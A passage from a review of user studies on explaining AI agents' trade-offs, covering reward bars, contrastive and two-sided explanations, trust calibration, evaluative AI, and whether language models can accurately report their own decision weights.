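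Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the program. It predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training. This supports using bars to find faults, although most of the people who saw them missed this one.

The prediction results were much less favourable. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and accuracy depended mainly on the situation. At four decision points, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations could not improve accuracy much. At some other points, the program acted counterintuitively, such as by attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing.

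At three decision points, the people with both kinds of explanation did worst and the control group did best. At one of them, a participant in the control group correctly guessed that the program would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, and some complained that it was confusing. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. So the group that described the program best was sometimes the worst at predicting it. Lee and colleagues' demonstrations had a similar drawback for easy predictions.

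### Naming what a program cares about

In the user studies reported in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon and colleagues asked people directly about programs' priorities. They trained several programs to drive on a simulated highway and several more to play the video game Pac-Man, each with different priorities. For example, they rewarded one driving program most for keeping to the right-hand lane and another most for speeding up. For each pair of objectives, participants said which one the program prioritized or whether it was indifferent. After exclusions, the highway study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159.

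Some participants saw short videos of the program, and others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers also varied whether scenes were picked at random or because the choice of action mattered a lot. The reward bars significantly improved participants' answers in both settings, but picking important moments helped only in Pac-Man.

People had trouble when two priorities were close. One driver earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars identified this preference 55 percent of the time with important moments and 44 percent with random moments. Without bars, they identified it 26 and 18 percent of the time, respectively, which is worse than guessing at random among the three answers. One Pac-Man program only slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, and no group identified this more than 31 percent of the time.

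The Pac-Man result is somewhat circular. The maze contains far more pills than ghosts, so the reward for each doesn't determine which of them a program pursues. Septon and colleagues therefore decided the right answers by watching the programs play several games and looking at their Q-values, the estimates of future reward. The bars show those same Q-values, so participants who had them could read off much of what the researchers had used to set the answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. Their study is good evidence that people without training can read such bars, but weaker evidence that they learn from them how the program will behave.

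Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added videos of what the program did not do. At a chosen moment, their software makes the driver take its second-best action and then lets it carry on as usual for a few steps. The viewer sees this path next to the real one. In one experiment, each of 115 people saw a single kind of explanation. In the other, each of 49 people saw three kinds, one for each of three drivers. The table gives the share of questions about the drivers' priorities that people answered correctly:

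| Explanation | 115 people, one kind each | 49 people, three kinds each |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the driver only | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of both paths | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos of both paths and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than everything else in both experiments. In the smaller experiment, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but this can't explain the result of the larger one. According to the descriptions of the materials, the bars-only explanation in both experiments showed bars for the action the driver took, while the combination also showed them for the rejected action. If so, only the combination let people compare the two actions objective by objective, and the improvement may have come from that comparison rather than from the videos.

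People did not prefer the explanations that helped them most. In the smaller experiment, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last and 28 ranked the videos first, although participants answered the fewest questions correctly with the videos. In the larger experiment, the people who saw only the driver were the least accurate, but their average satisfaction was 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.29 for the combination. None of the differences in satisfaction or confidence were significant.

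In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with programs that each pursued a single goal. They asked 100 people to identify which of four goals a Pac-Man program had, using four types of explanation. People were right 53 percent of the time with a video of the program in a similar situation and 22.5 percent of the time with a saliency map, when guessing would give 25 percent. People's accuracy did not correlate with how well they thought they understood an explanation. When they read a description of the program's next action, those who felt more confident were right less often. A company that chose an explanation by asking users which was clearest could therefore easily pick a bad one.

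### What each task measured

All of these researchers wanted to know whether people understood the system, but someone could succeed at each task while lacking knowledge that another task required:

| Task | Studies | What people could succeed without knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a plan fits given priorities | Sukkerd and colleagues | The robot's own weights |
| Find a better plan | Eifler and colleagues, Fouilhé and colleagues | Why the software produced a particular plan |
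| Predict the next action | Anderson and colleagues | The objectives, if a rule of thumb works |
| Describe how the program decides | Anderson and colleagues | What it will do next |
| Name the program's priorities | Septon and colleagues, Amitai and colleagues | How much of one objective it would give up for another |

The larger effect in one study therefore doesn't show that contrastive explanations work better than reward bars. Only Amitai and colleagues compared the two on the same task, and they found no significant difference between reward bars and their contrastive videos, which showed both paths. None of these experiments compared bars with written explanations like those of Sukkerd and colleagues.

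Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed using four tests together. Two cover what people know about the objectives and their weights. In one, people describe these in their own words, and in the other, they pick the relevant objectives from a list and give each a weight. The other two tests cover behaviour. People choose the best of several courses of action, or demonstrate what they think the system would do. Someone told that the robot counts a collision as 18 minutes knows the weights exactly but may not foresee that it will take route G, while a colleague who has watched it make a hundred deliveries may foresee the route without being able to give the figure.

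The test by demonstration has the further advantage of taking the size of a mistake into account. If R* is the reward for the best course of action and R is the reward for the person's demonstration, the score is

1 − (R* − R) / R*

A route that is almost as good as the best one earns almost full marks.

Later work suggests that knowing about the features in a reward function and understanding the resulting behaviour do not always go together. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, simplified descriptions of a reward function by grouping features with similar rewards. They tested people on two tasks, moving through a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, people knew less about the features when the grouping distorted the rewards more. The distortion was also related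 to how well people understood the resulting behaviour, but only in the grid task. More complex explanations were associated with a higher mental workload.

Another possible measure is whether people can correct a robot. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot named the objective it was unsure about, and people corrected it by guiding it through the movement they wanted. Their demonstrations gave better estimates of the intended priorities, provided that the software treated some demonstrations as more reliable than others. People who had only watched the robot's planned movement often misidentified the objective causing the problem.

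However, when the robot named one objective, people's demonstrations varied more on the others, which suggests people were paying less attention to those. A short explanation of a trade-off might have the same side effect. If the delivery robot explained route C only in terms of time and safety, the user might not think to check how many private offices the route passes.

### Preference strength and conflict

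None of these experiments isolated the effect of showing people how strongly the system preferred its choice or how strongly its objectives conflicted. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants received alternatives, gains, losses and a verdict together, but not how strongly the system preferred its choice. Eifler and colleagues' participants learned which goals were incompatible, but not how close they were to being compatible. People could work out both the strength of the preference and the degree of conflict from reward bars by adding them up, but the bars also showed them what the objectives were and which action each one favoured. Participants in the reward-bar studies only had to say which objective a driver put first, not by how much.

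*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) comes closest to testing whether trade-off explanations help people judge a choice. It compared many ways of explaining a reward function, including giving people direct information about the reward. Direct information worked well for both simple and complicated reward functions, which is some evidence that people can use a list of weights. But complete or nearly complete information went with a higher workload. Grouping features was the next most effective approach, and it reduced the workload when the reward function was complicated. People understood less as the number of features increased.

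These results don't carry over directly, because weights apply to every choice a robot makes, while the margin and the degree of conflict belong to a particular one. Researchers could easily design a suitable experiment by showing people the choice of A over B and the choice of C over D. One group would learn only which route won, a second would also learn the margin of 0.5, and a third would learn the margin and the totals for and against. Everyone would then say whether the robot would still choose the same route if its weight on time fell from 0.4 to 0.3 and its other weights rose in proportion. It would still choose A, but it would switch from C to D. The first two groups couldn't tell the two cases apart from the information they had. Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for reporting conflict is based on what people could work out from the numbers, without evidence that they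 do.

### Assigned priorities, paid participants and small worlds

Sukkerd et al. and Eifler et al. told participants what to value so that there would be a right answer to grade. This removes what may be the hardest part of judging a trade-off. Someone waiting for a real package has no assigned weight for each collision and can't calculate that one route totals 17 and the other 16. They have to decide by feel whether five minutes are worth 0.4 collisions, and a robot's explanation that they are not might persuade them. Assigned weights protect participants from this persuasion, so explanations may be less effective at exposing bad choices outside the experiments.

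Fixing participants' priorities could also hide a benefit of explanations. Eifler and colleagues' method is partly meant to help people reconsider their goals, but participants in their study could not do this because the points for each goal never changed. A forestry expert did reconsider their goals while testing R-XIMO, but this is evidence from only one person.

The participants were not typical users either. Sukkerd and colleagues accepted only people who had completed more than 50,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk, with an approval rate above 97 percent. These workers are used to following instructions exactly, and an office worker waiting for a parcel would probably check the robot's figures less carefully. On the other hand, paid participants have little reason to persist. In the study by Eifler and colleagues, many stopped once they had earned the smallest bonus, while a professional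 planner might spend hours on the same conflicts. Some studies also excluded many participants, for reasons such as failing an attention check or finishing too quickly. Septon and colleagues excluded 37 of 164 people from the highway study, and Amitai and colleagues excluded 32 of 147 from their larger experiment.

The settings were also small. Sukkerd and colleagues' maps all had the same layout, with obstacles and offices in different places, and involved three objectives. Anderson and colleagues built their own game because commercial ones offer too many possible moves for a controlled study. The highway drivers had three things to gain and one to avoid. People already struggled with six reward bars for each of four actions, so it is hard to predict from these results how they would cope with the tank purchase's seventeen objectives.

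Participants in Sukkerd and colleagues' study could also rely on the robot's estimates of time, collisions and intrusion, because those same estimates determined the right answer. A real robot may badly underestimate the collisions on the route it chooses. A user who correctly compared the robot's estimates for that route and an alternative would then still approve the wrong route.

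## Whether admitting conflict raises or lowers trust

A user who can't check the robot's estimates has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose the robot takes route C and reports that the reasons came to 3.2 points for it and 2.7 against. Supporters of such admissions expect people to rely on the robot when the reasons clearly favor its choice, and to look more carefully when the choice is close or has serious downsides. Others worry that people will mistake the admission for hesitation, or lose track of a long explanation, and stop trusting a robot that chose well.

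Less trust can be good or bad, depending on which choices people stop trusting. Suppose a robot proposes ten routes, and eight of them suit the user. A user who accepts all ten is right eight times. If an explanation leads the user to reject the two bad routes, they are right ten times. If it leads them to reject two good routes instead, they are right only six times. A questionnaire about trust might show the same drop in both cases.

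Researchers aim for appropriate trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measures this by whether people switch from their own first answer to an AI's suggestion. Switching from a wrong answer to a right one is warranted trust, switching to a wrong suggestion is overtrust, and keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right is undertrust. When a wrong suggestion differed from their own answer and came with a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for experienced people.

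Admitting conflict can help users judge when to trust a robot only if choices with strong reasons on both sides are wrong for the user more often than other choices. This is plausible when the robot may weigh the objectives differently from the user, because a small difference in weights can reverse a close choice but not a clear one. Admitting conflict helps less with measurement errors, which can make a bad route look clearly best.

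### Full, contrastive and missing explanations

Winikoff tested how explanations affect trust, using the method that shortens a BDI agent's full list of reasons to those that distinguish its action from an alternative. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, another shortened (contrastive) ones, and a third none. For example, when the robot took ingredients from a cupboard, the full explanation gave five reasons, including that the robot wanted to make pancakes. The contrastive explanation gave only one, that all the ingredients were at home.

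Of the 161 people who responded, Winikoff excluded 30 for failing at least one of two attention checks. He excluded another 27 because their answers to a short and a long set of questions about trust differed too much, which left 104. The second exclusion is a weakness because it depended on the outcome the experiment was measuring.

People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. The table gives the median trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

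| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last row is uncertain because two passages in the paper give the two medians for full explanations in opposite order. Either way, each system's median is lowest with full explanations. But neither kind of explanation differed significantly from no explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that explaining a choice raises trust.

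After each situation, Winikoff also asked participants whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six situations, people given full explanations were significantly less positive than people given none. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula when the first side was ready. In the other, the drone headed for a charging station because its battery was low. Both actions were sensible, so the extra doubt was undeserved. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can undermine justified trust. Yet when participants later compared the two kinds of explanation, they preferred the full one in exactly these two situations.

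Winikoff suspects that explanations which are too long or complex reduce trust. Confusing content may also have reduced it. Two of the drone's full explanations mention guiding a first responder, although its job at the time was to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions leave this out.

The experiment varied the length and focus of the explanations, but none of them mentioned a drawback of the chosen action or a conflict between objectives. The results therefore don't show whether admitting conflict raises or lowers trust. The experiment also measured only how much people trusted the systems. Those systems always acted properly, so higher trust was more appropriate, but the same short explanations might also have raised trust in a robot that was making mistakes.

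### Explanations people like and explanations that help

Even if long explanations reduce trust, people don't seem to want them cut to a single reason. Winikoff and Sidorenko asked people to imagine a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home when they usually walk or cycle. Participants ranked five explanations. The odds that they preferred an explanation were about 11 times as high if it included a valuing, in this case that the bus was quicker than walking and that the assistant believed speed mattered most to the user.

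Participants preferred the explanation that combined this valuing with the beliefs that money was available and a bicycle was not. It ranked above shorter explanations with only the valuing or only the beliefs, and above a longer one that added the assistant's goal and how the ticket served it. Winikoff and Sidorenko concluded that the single-factor explanations in some earlier research were too short. However, the valuing mentioned only the criterion on which the bus was the best option. It didn't mention that the bus costs money and walking is free, so the survey doesn't show how people react to being told the disadvantages of a choice.

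Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, also found that people prefer a few relevant reasons. They described a kitchen robot that does surprising things, such as going to the dishwasher when the user has asked it to clear cups from a table. Their 33 participants rated the usefulness of different explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38, those with an extensive list of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.88, and those that only named the action averaged 1.53.

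These ratings don't show whether people would notice when a robot is wrong. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that tested this with a simulated self-driving car. Participants directed the car through a city with roadblocks, and at each junction an assistant suggested a direction and explained why. About 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained a giveaway, such as a reference to the weather. Participants had learned to look for these giveaways, so careful ones could tell which suggestions to reject.

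In the first study, 30 people used written explanations, decision trees and pictures with important areas highlighted. Written explanations were the most popular, and people accepted wrong advice less often with them than with the pictures. But decision trees, the least popular format, led to the fewest mistakes in a row, and people did not generally perform best with the format they preferred.

The second study, with 60 people, compared ways of choosing a format for each person. One method picked formats the person had said they liked. Another also considered how well the person had done with each format, and gave this more weight when the software predicted a mistake. Some of the participants tried both of these methods, and the others compared different ones. Those who tried both gave more positive feedback along the way with the first method, but they also accepted significantly more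 wrong advice with it.

Silva and colleagues varied the format of the explanations, not whether they disclosed a conflict. But their result is another reason not to rely on users' stated preferences when deciding whether a robot should mention drawbacks.

### Mentioning a drawback

Research on recommendations is more relevant to the question, because some recommenders tell people the drawbacks of what they recommend. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025) showed 129 people explanations of why a system had recommended popular films. One-sided explanations listed three attractive features, while two-sided ones listed two and a mild drawback, such as graphic violence. People trusted the system significantly more with one-sided explanations (3.31 against 2.99 on a scale from 1 to 5). They also found these explanations more satisfying, clearer and more useful for assessing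 the film.

The wording may explain part of the difference. The drawback always came last, after "however", and several participants complained that this left a bad impression. The two-sided explanations also contained one fewer attractive feature. A robot that ended every explanation with the risk of collision might get a similar reaction, and a designer could test whether putting the risk first helps.

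The trust question asked whether people doubted that the system would recommend films they would like. A low score meant that people expected to like its films less, and Ahmad and colleagues could not check whether those expectations were right. A viewer who dislikes violence and skips a violent film after reading the warning has used the explanation well. A bad film also wastes an evening at most, so the stakes are lower than in choosing a route, where a mistake can injure a pedestrian.

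The stakes may explain why earlier studies disagree. According to Ahmad and colleagues' review, Pu and Chen found that two-sided explanations can increase trust, particularly when people expect trade-offs, and Muhammad and colleagues found that people responded well to them for hotels. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference for restaurants, and several studies of films and online reviews favoured one-sided messages. Someone choosing between a fast route and a safe one expects a trade-off, so the hotel results are probably a better guide to robots than the film results. However, a robot's user may not bear the drawbacks of a choice, whereas a hotel guest usually does.

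Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured whether two-sided explanations help people place their trust. They asked high-school graduates to judge an AI model's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

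| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Arguments only for the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which suggests better-placed trust. Palod and colleagues write that no other explanation did this, but in their figures the summaries did too, to a lesser extent. People who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly overall, the same as those who saw arguments on both sides. The two-sided explanations stand out only because people accepted few wrong answers, which matters most when a wrong answer could do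 serious harm.

Even that result is uncertain. With 25 people in each group, the difference between 54.2 and 46.9 percent is about seven judgements, and the main text includes no significance test for it. When people thought they might solve a problem given time, 64.0 percent of their judgements were correct with two-sided explanations and 47.4 percent with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, the order reversed, with 61.5 percent correct for two-sided explanations and 80.0 percent for the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but the reversal fits the worry that counterarguments can unsettle people who would otherwise have judged correctly.

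An exam answer also differs from a route because any argument that a correct answer is wrong must contain a mistake, while a route can have a real drawback and still be the right choice. Route C is less safe than route D even for a user whose priorities make C the better choice, and the robot's admission tells the user about that drawback. Someone who treated every drawback as a sign of error would reject good routes, and Palod and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how often people would do that.

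Disclosing uncertainty shows people how likely a system is to be wrong, but not why. Palod and colleagues summarise a 2020 experiment in which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy displayed an AI's confidence in each prediction. This brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell right from wrong predictions that had the same confidence. A robot that only labelled its choices as "close" might have the same problem. If 40 of 100 choices with this label were wrong for the user, the user would have good reason to be careful with all 100, but the label wouldn't help them find the 40. If the robot also says that it gave up safety for speed, users who care more about safety can tell which choices to question.

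### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that AI systems that support human decisions should often make no recommendation. He describes two friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives an answer, even when unsure, and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, although most AI tools resemble him. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls these tools' approach "recommend and defend".

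Miller objects that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. Some accept it even when it is wrong, while others distrust the system and ignore it even when it is right. He considers contrastive explanations part of the problem because they give only the evidence for the recommended option and against the others. Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations partly avoid this by reporting what a rejected route would have gained, but they still end with the robot's own judgment.

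In Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, the system may narrow down the options, and the person decides which ones to examine. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diseases. A doctor who selects one of them sees which symptoms count for and against it. Miller bases his proposal partly on Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about all the options did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who formed an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

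In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal with 302 people who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. A third saw only the evidence about the predicted price, without being told which price it was. The model was wrong for half of the 12 houses.

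People who saw the evidence for all three prices made significantly better judgements than either of the other groups and took about as long. They trusted the model less, but were better at judging when to trust it. They agreed with its wrong predictions 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for people who saw a recommendation, though they also disagreed with its right predictions more often (24.4 percent compared with 17.8 percent).

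Whether withholding the recommendation is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. If people's rates of agreement stayed the same, they would respond correctly to the model more often without a recommendation only if the model were wrong in more than about 24 percent of cases. If it were wrong in 10 percent, people would respond correctly in about 77 percent of cases with a recommendation and 73 percent without one. Agreement rates might well change with a more reliable model, and some mistakes are worse than others. Still, a test in which half the predictions are wrong favours any method that makes people sceptical.

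Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their judgements in writing. When two prices had similarly strong evidence, some people who saw the evidence for all three prices noticed that the choice was close. They then relied on their own knowledge of houses or picked the price that seemed slightly better. None of these experiments comes much closer to showing that people can recognise and use conflicting evidence. But when the strongest evidence supported the wrong price, many people followed it, and for one house everybody did. Showing both sides gives little protection if the system's evidence is misleading.

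A later experiment, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), found no benefit. It asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Participants received no help, a recommendation, evidence for and against, both the recommendation and the evidence, or two buttons that revealed the evidence on request. The version with buttons was closest to Miller's proposal because it left people in control.

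Kornowicz scored each estimate by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The average was 0.173 with a recommendation, 0.200 with no help and 0.230 with the buttons, but the five groups did not differ significantly. Participants with the buttons took about 52 seconds per estimate, versus 41 for those with only a recommendation. About 63 percent of participants with the buttons opened the evidence in every round.

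The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues displayed some evidence from the start, while Kornowicz made people ask for it. Le and colleagues used six features of a house, while Kornowicz used 20 facts about a person, including height and whether they ate meat. Kornowicz's AI was also not much better at the task than the participants. However, Le and colleagues did not test a group without AI help, so their result shows only that evidence for every option was better than other kinds of AI support.

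Miller anticipated some of these difficulties, noting that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. He hopes people will engage more if they control which options to examine, but Kornowicz's result suggests that control alone isn't enough. Kornowicz points out, however, that having laypeople estimate incomes is a poor test of a method meant for consequential decisions that may require expertise.

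Miller limits his proposal to infrequent, fairly important decisions where an accountable person has time to explore the options. That excludes a delivery robot at a junction, which has to choose for itself. The proposal could apply to the building manager who decides which routes the robot may use. The manager could examine the evidence for and against C and D before learning which one the robot's weights favour. The manager might then notice the loss of safety before getting attached to the faster route.

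Declining to recommend a route may suit a person waiting for a package less well than it suits an expert. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that when an AI declines to give advice, it reduces the mental burden on people who consider themselves experts, because they don't have to reconcile its advice with their own judgement. Under this theory, people who feel less competent still have to make the decision, and also have to work out why the system didn't advise them. If the theory is right, a robot would serve a newcomer to the building better by recommending a route and mentioning its main drawback.

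## Whether an explanation matches what decided the choice

An explanation can describe the options accurately but be unfaithful, because it misstates what produced the choice. Suppose a robot recommends route C and explains that C is quicker than D but less safe. Both statements are true, and a user might well trust the robot more for admitting the drawback. But the robot may have picked C because an old rule keeps it away from lifts, without comparing the two routes' safety. A user who relied on the explanation would then wrongly expect the robot to switch to D if C became more dangerous.

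How easily this can happen depends on where the system gets its explanations:

| System | Source of the explanation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with explicit weights | The numbers it used to choose | The wording implies more than the planner did |
| Learned system with a separate reward for each objective | The estimates it used to choose | The estimates are wrong |
| System with a stand-in model | A second model that imitates it | The second model makes the same choices for other reasons |
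| Language model | Text it writes about itself | The text has no fixed connection to the choice |

### From exact weights to imitations

A planner that counts each expected collision on a route as 18 extra minutes stores the number 18, so a simple program can copy it into an explanation. Engineers can check that explanation by changing the 18 to 10 and running the planner again in the fourth building, where it should then take route J instead of G.

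Even here, the wording can imply a step that did not happen. "I rejected J because the time saved was not worth the additional collisions" suggests that the planner considered J before choosing G. In Sukkerd and colleagues' method, the search that finds J starts only after the planner has chosen G. This hardly matters if the planner always finds the optimal plan, since J could not have won anyway because it is worse overall. It matters more if the planner stops at the first acceptable plan because there are too many to search. That planner may never have found J, which could even be the better route, and the accurate explanation would then be that it did not consider J.

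Reward decomposition estimates the future reward for each objective separately, and the system picks the action with the highest total. The bars in the explanation show the parts of that total, so they are faithful even when the estimates are wrong. Anderson and colleagues' game program wrongly predicted penalties for harming its own side, but those predictions entered its calculation, so an explanation that left them out would have been less faithful.

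Some errors in the bars don't affect the choice. Suppose C's real advantage over D is 3.2 points for time and its real disadvantages are 2.4 for safety and 0.3 for non-intrusion, but the robot has learned 3.9, 3.1 and 0.3. The margin is 0.5 either way, so the robot picks C in both cases. Someone who checked only its choices would find nothing wrong, although the bars overstate both C's advantage in time and its disadvantage in safety.

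The explanation is less closely tied to the choice in a common design where one neural network picks the action and another estimates its value. The bars show the second network's estimates. The first network is trained to pick actions that the second rates highly, but it may not pick the highest-rated one, and the bars would then favour an action the robot did not take.

Stand-in models are further removed from the choice. TREX, for example, bases its conclusions on newly trained policies that imitate the original system. Suppose engineers train a small decision tree on the delivery robot's log, and the tree predicts its route correctly on 95 of 100 trips. The robot cuts through the offices when its battery is low, which usually happens in the afternoon, but the tree's rule is that it does so after three o'clock. If someone charged the robot at lunchtime, the tree would predict the wrong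 route that afternoon. Engineers could discover the mistake by changing only the battery level and watching which route the robot takes.

The five wrong predictions may also matter more than one would expect from their number, because they are probably concentrated among close choices, which are often the ones people want explained.

A language model that chooses between routes has no list of objective weights for a program to print. The same network also writes the explanation, and learning to write plausible text does not guarantee that what it writes about itself is true. To test the explanation, researchers have to measure separately how much weight the model gives each objective and compare the results with what it writes.

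### Asking language models for their weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Self-Interpretability* with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision-makers and gave each a different kind of decision. "Macbeth", for example, chose between condos, and "Thor" between refrigerators. Within each kind of decision, the two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. Each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute and chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

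A negative weight meant that the decision-maker wanted less of something, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models therefore could not guess the weights from knowing what people usually like. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. These examples never mentioned the weights.
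2. They had the model make 50 new choices for each decision-maker. From these they measured the weights it was using, with logistic regression, a method that finds the weights under which the observed choices are most probable.
3. They asked the model to imagine making such a choice and to state how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without stating the choice. They did this ten times for each decision-maker and averaged the answers.

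The model made each choice and each report in a separate conversation, so it could not work out the weights by looking back at its choices.

To see whether practice would help, Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. Finally, they tested weights that the models already had. They introduced 100 new decision-makers without any example choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of what each would prefer. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship:

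| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned and measured | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Measured and stated | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Measured and stated, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Measured and stated, for weights the models already had | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that the models had largely adopted the assigned weights. The second shows that they could describe those weights moderately well, although no example had stated them. As a check, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which had not seen the example choices. The weights those models reported were almost uncorrelated with the measured ones (0.10 and −0.01), so the fine-tuned models were not just making sensible guesses.

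Training on reports helped considerably, and the benefit carried over to weights that the models already had. The carryover is harder to interpret because those weights were not random. A model could use general knowledge to describe what Jean Valjean would probably want, without any access to how it chooses for him. But the models had the same general knowledge before the training, so that knowledge doesn't easily explain the improvement. Part of the improvement might instead come from learning what a good report looks like, such as how often to use negative numbers.

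Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may, as a side effect, have made it tend to state matching weights. That would matter little to a user who only wants accurate weights, but it would affect how far anyone should trust a model's reports about other aspects of its behaviour. The experiments covered only choices between options with several attributes.

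The highest correlation researchers have found for people describing their own weights is about 0.80, which is not much higher than the trained models'.

### What a listener could do with the stated weights

A rough calculation gives an idea of how useful such reports would be. Treat the measured weights and the stated weights as two arrows in a space with one dimension for each attribute. If the weights average about zero, the cosine of the angle between the arrows is roughly the correlation, r. Suppose also that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. Someone who used the stated weights to predict the model's choices would then be right in this share of cases:

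1 − arccos(r) / π

For a correlation of 0.54, the angle is about 57 degrees and the share is 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For 0.75, the best result after training, the share is 77 percent. The models' reports may be somewhat better than these figures, because estimates of five weights from 50 choices are imprecise, and errors in them lower the correlation even when a report is exactly right.

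The wrong predictions would mostly be about close choices. Suppose the delivery robot used a language model that weighted time, safety and non-intrusion at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 but reported 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2. A user would still correctly predict that the robot chooses A over B. But with the reported weights, C scores 5.65 and D scores 5.85, so the user would expect the robot to choose D when it actually chooses C.

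These results are encouraging but indirect evidence about preference strength. A listener who knows the weights and the options' scores can calculate the margin, which the choice alone does not reveal. But a correlation does not measure the overall size of the stated weights. If a model stated all its weights at half their true size, every calculated margin would also be halved, while the correlation would stay the same. Plunkett and colleagues also never asked a model how much it preferred one particular condo to another.

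The experiment did not test conflict. Macbeth's weights are the same for every pair of condos, but the reasons on each side depend on the pair. When a model is evenly split between two condos, the experiment doesn't show whether the model could say if it is indifferent or conflicted. A follow-up would be fairly simple. Researchers could use the weights already measured to add up the reasons for each condo, then ask the model for the same two totals and compare. The most informative pairs would have equal margins but very different totals, like the two buildings where the robot's margin was 0.5.

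*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests five language models on 541 cases in which notes about a user support different answers, for example because a preference depends on a situation the user hasn't mentioned. The models recognised these conflicts more reliably than they adjusted the firmness of their advice or asked for the missing information. But the conflicts were visible in the notes, and a model might describe them well and still be unable to report a conflict among its own priorities.

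### Leaving the conflicts to a solver

Developers can avoid relying on self-description by having a different program work out the explanation. In the planning system by Fouilhé and colleagues, language models handle the conversation, and a solver calculates which goals conflict. The solver finds the minimal unsolvable goal subsets and also "minimal correction sets", which are the user's options for resolving all the conflicts. Dropping every goal in a correction set makes the remaining goals achievable, and keeping any goal in the set would leave a conflict.

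The robot with 27 minutes of battery has four goals: to visit the lab, the library and the workshop, and to avoid the private offices. These goals have three minimal correction sets. The user can drop the lab, the library, or both the workshop and the goal of avoiding the offices.

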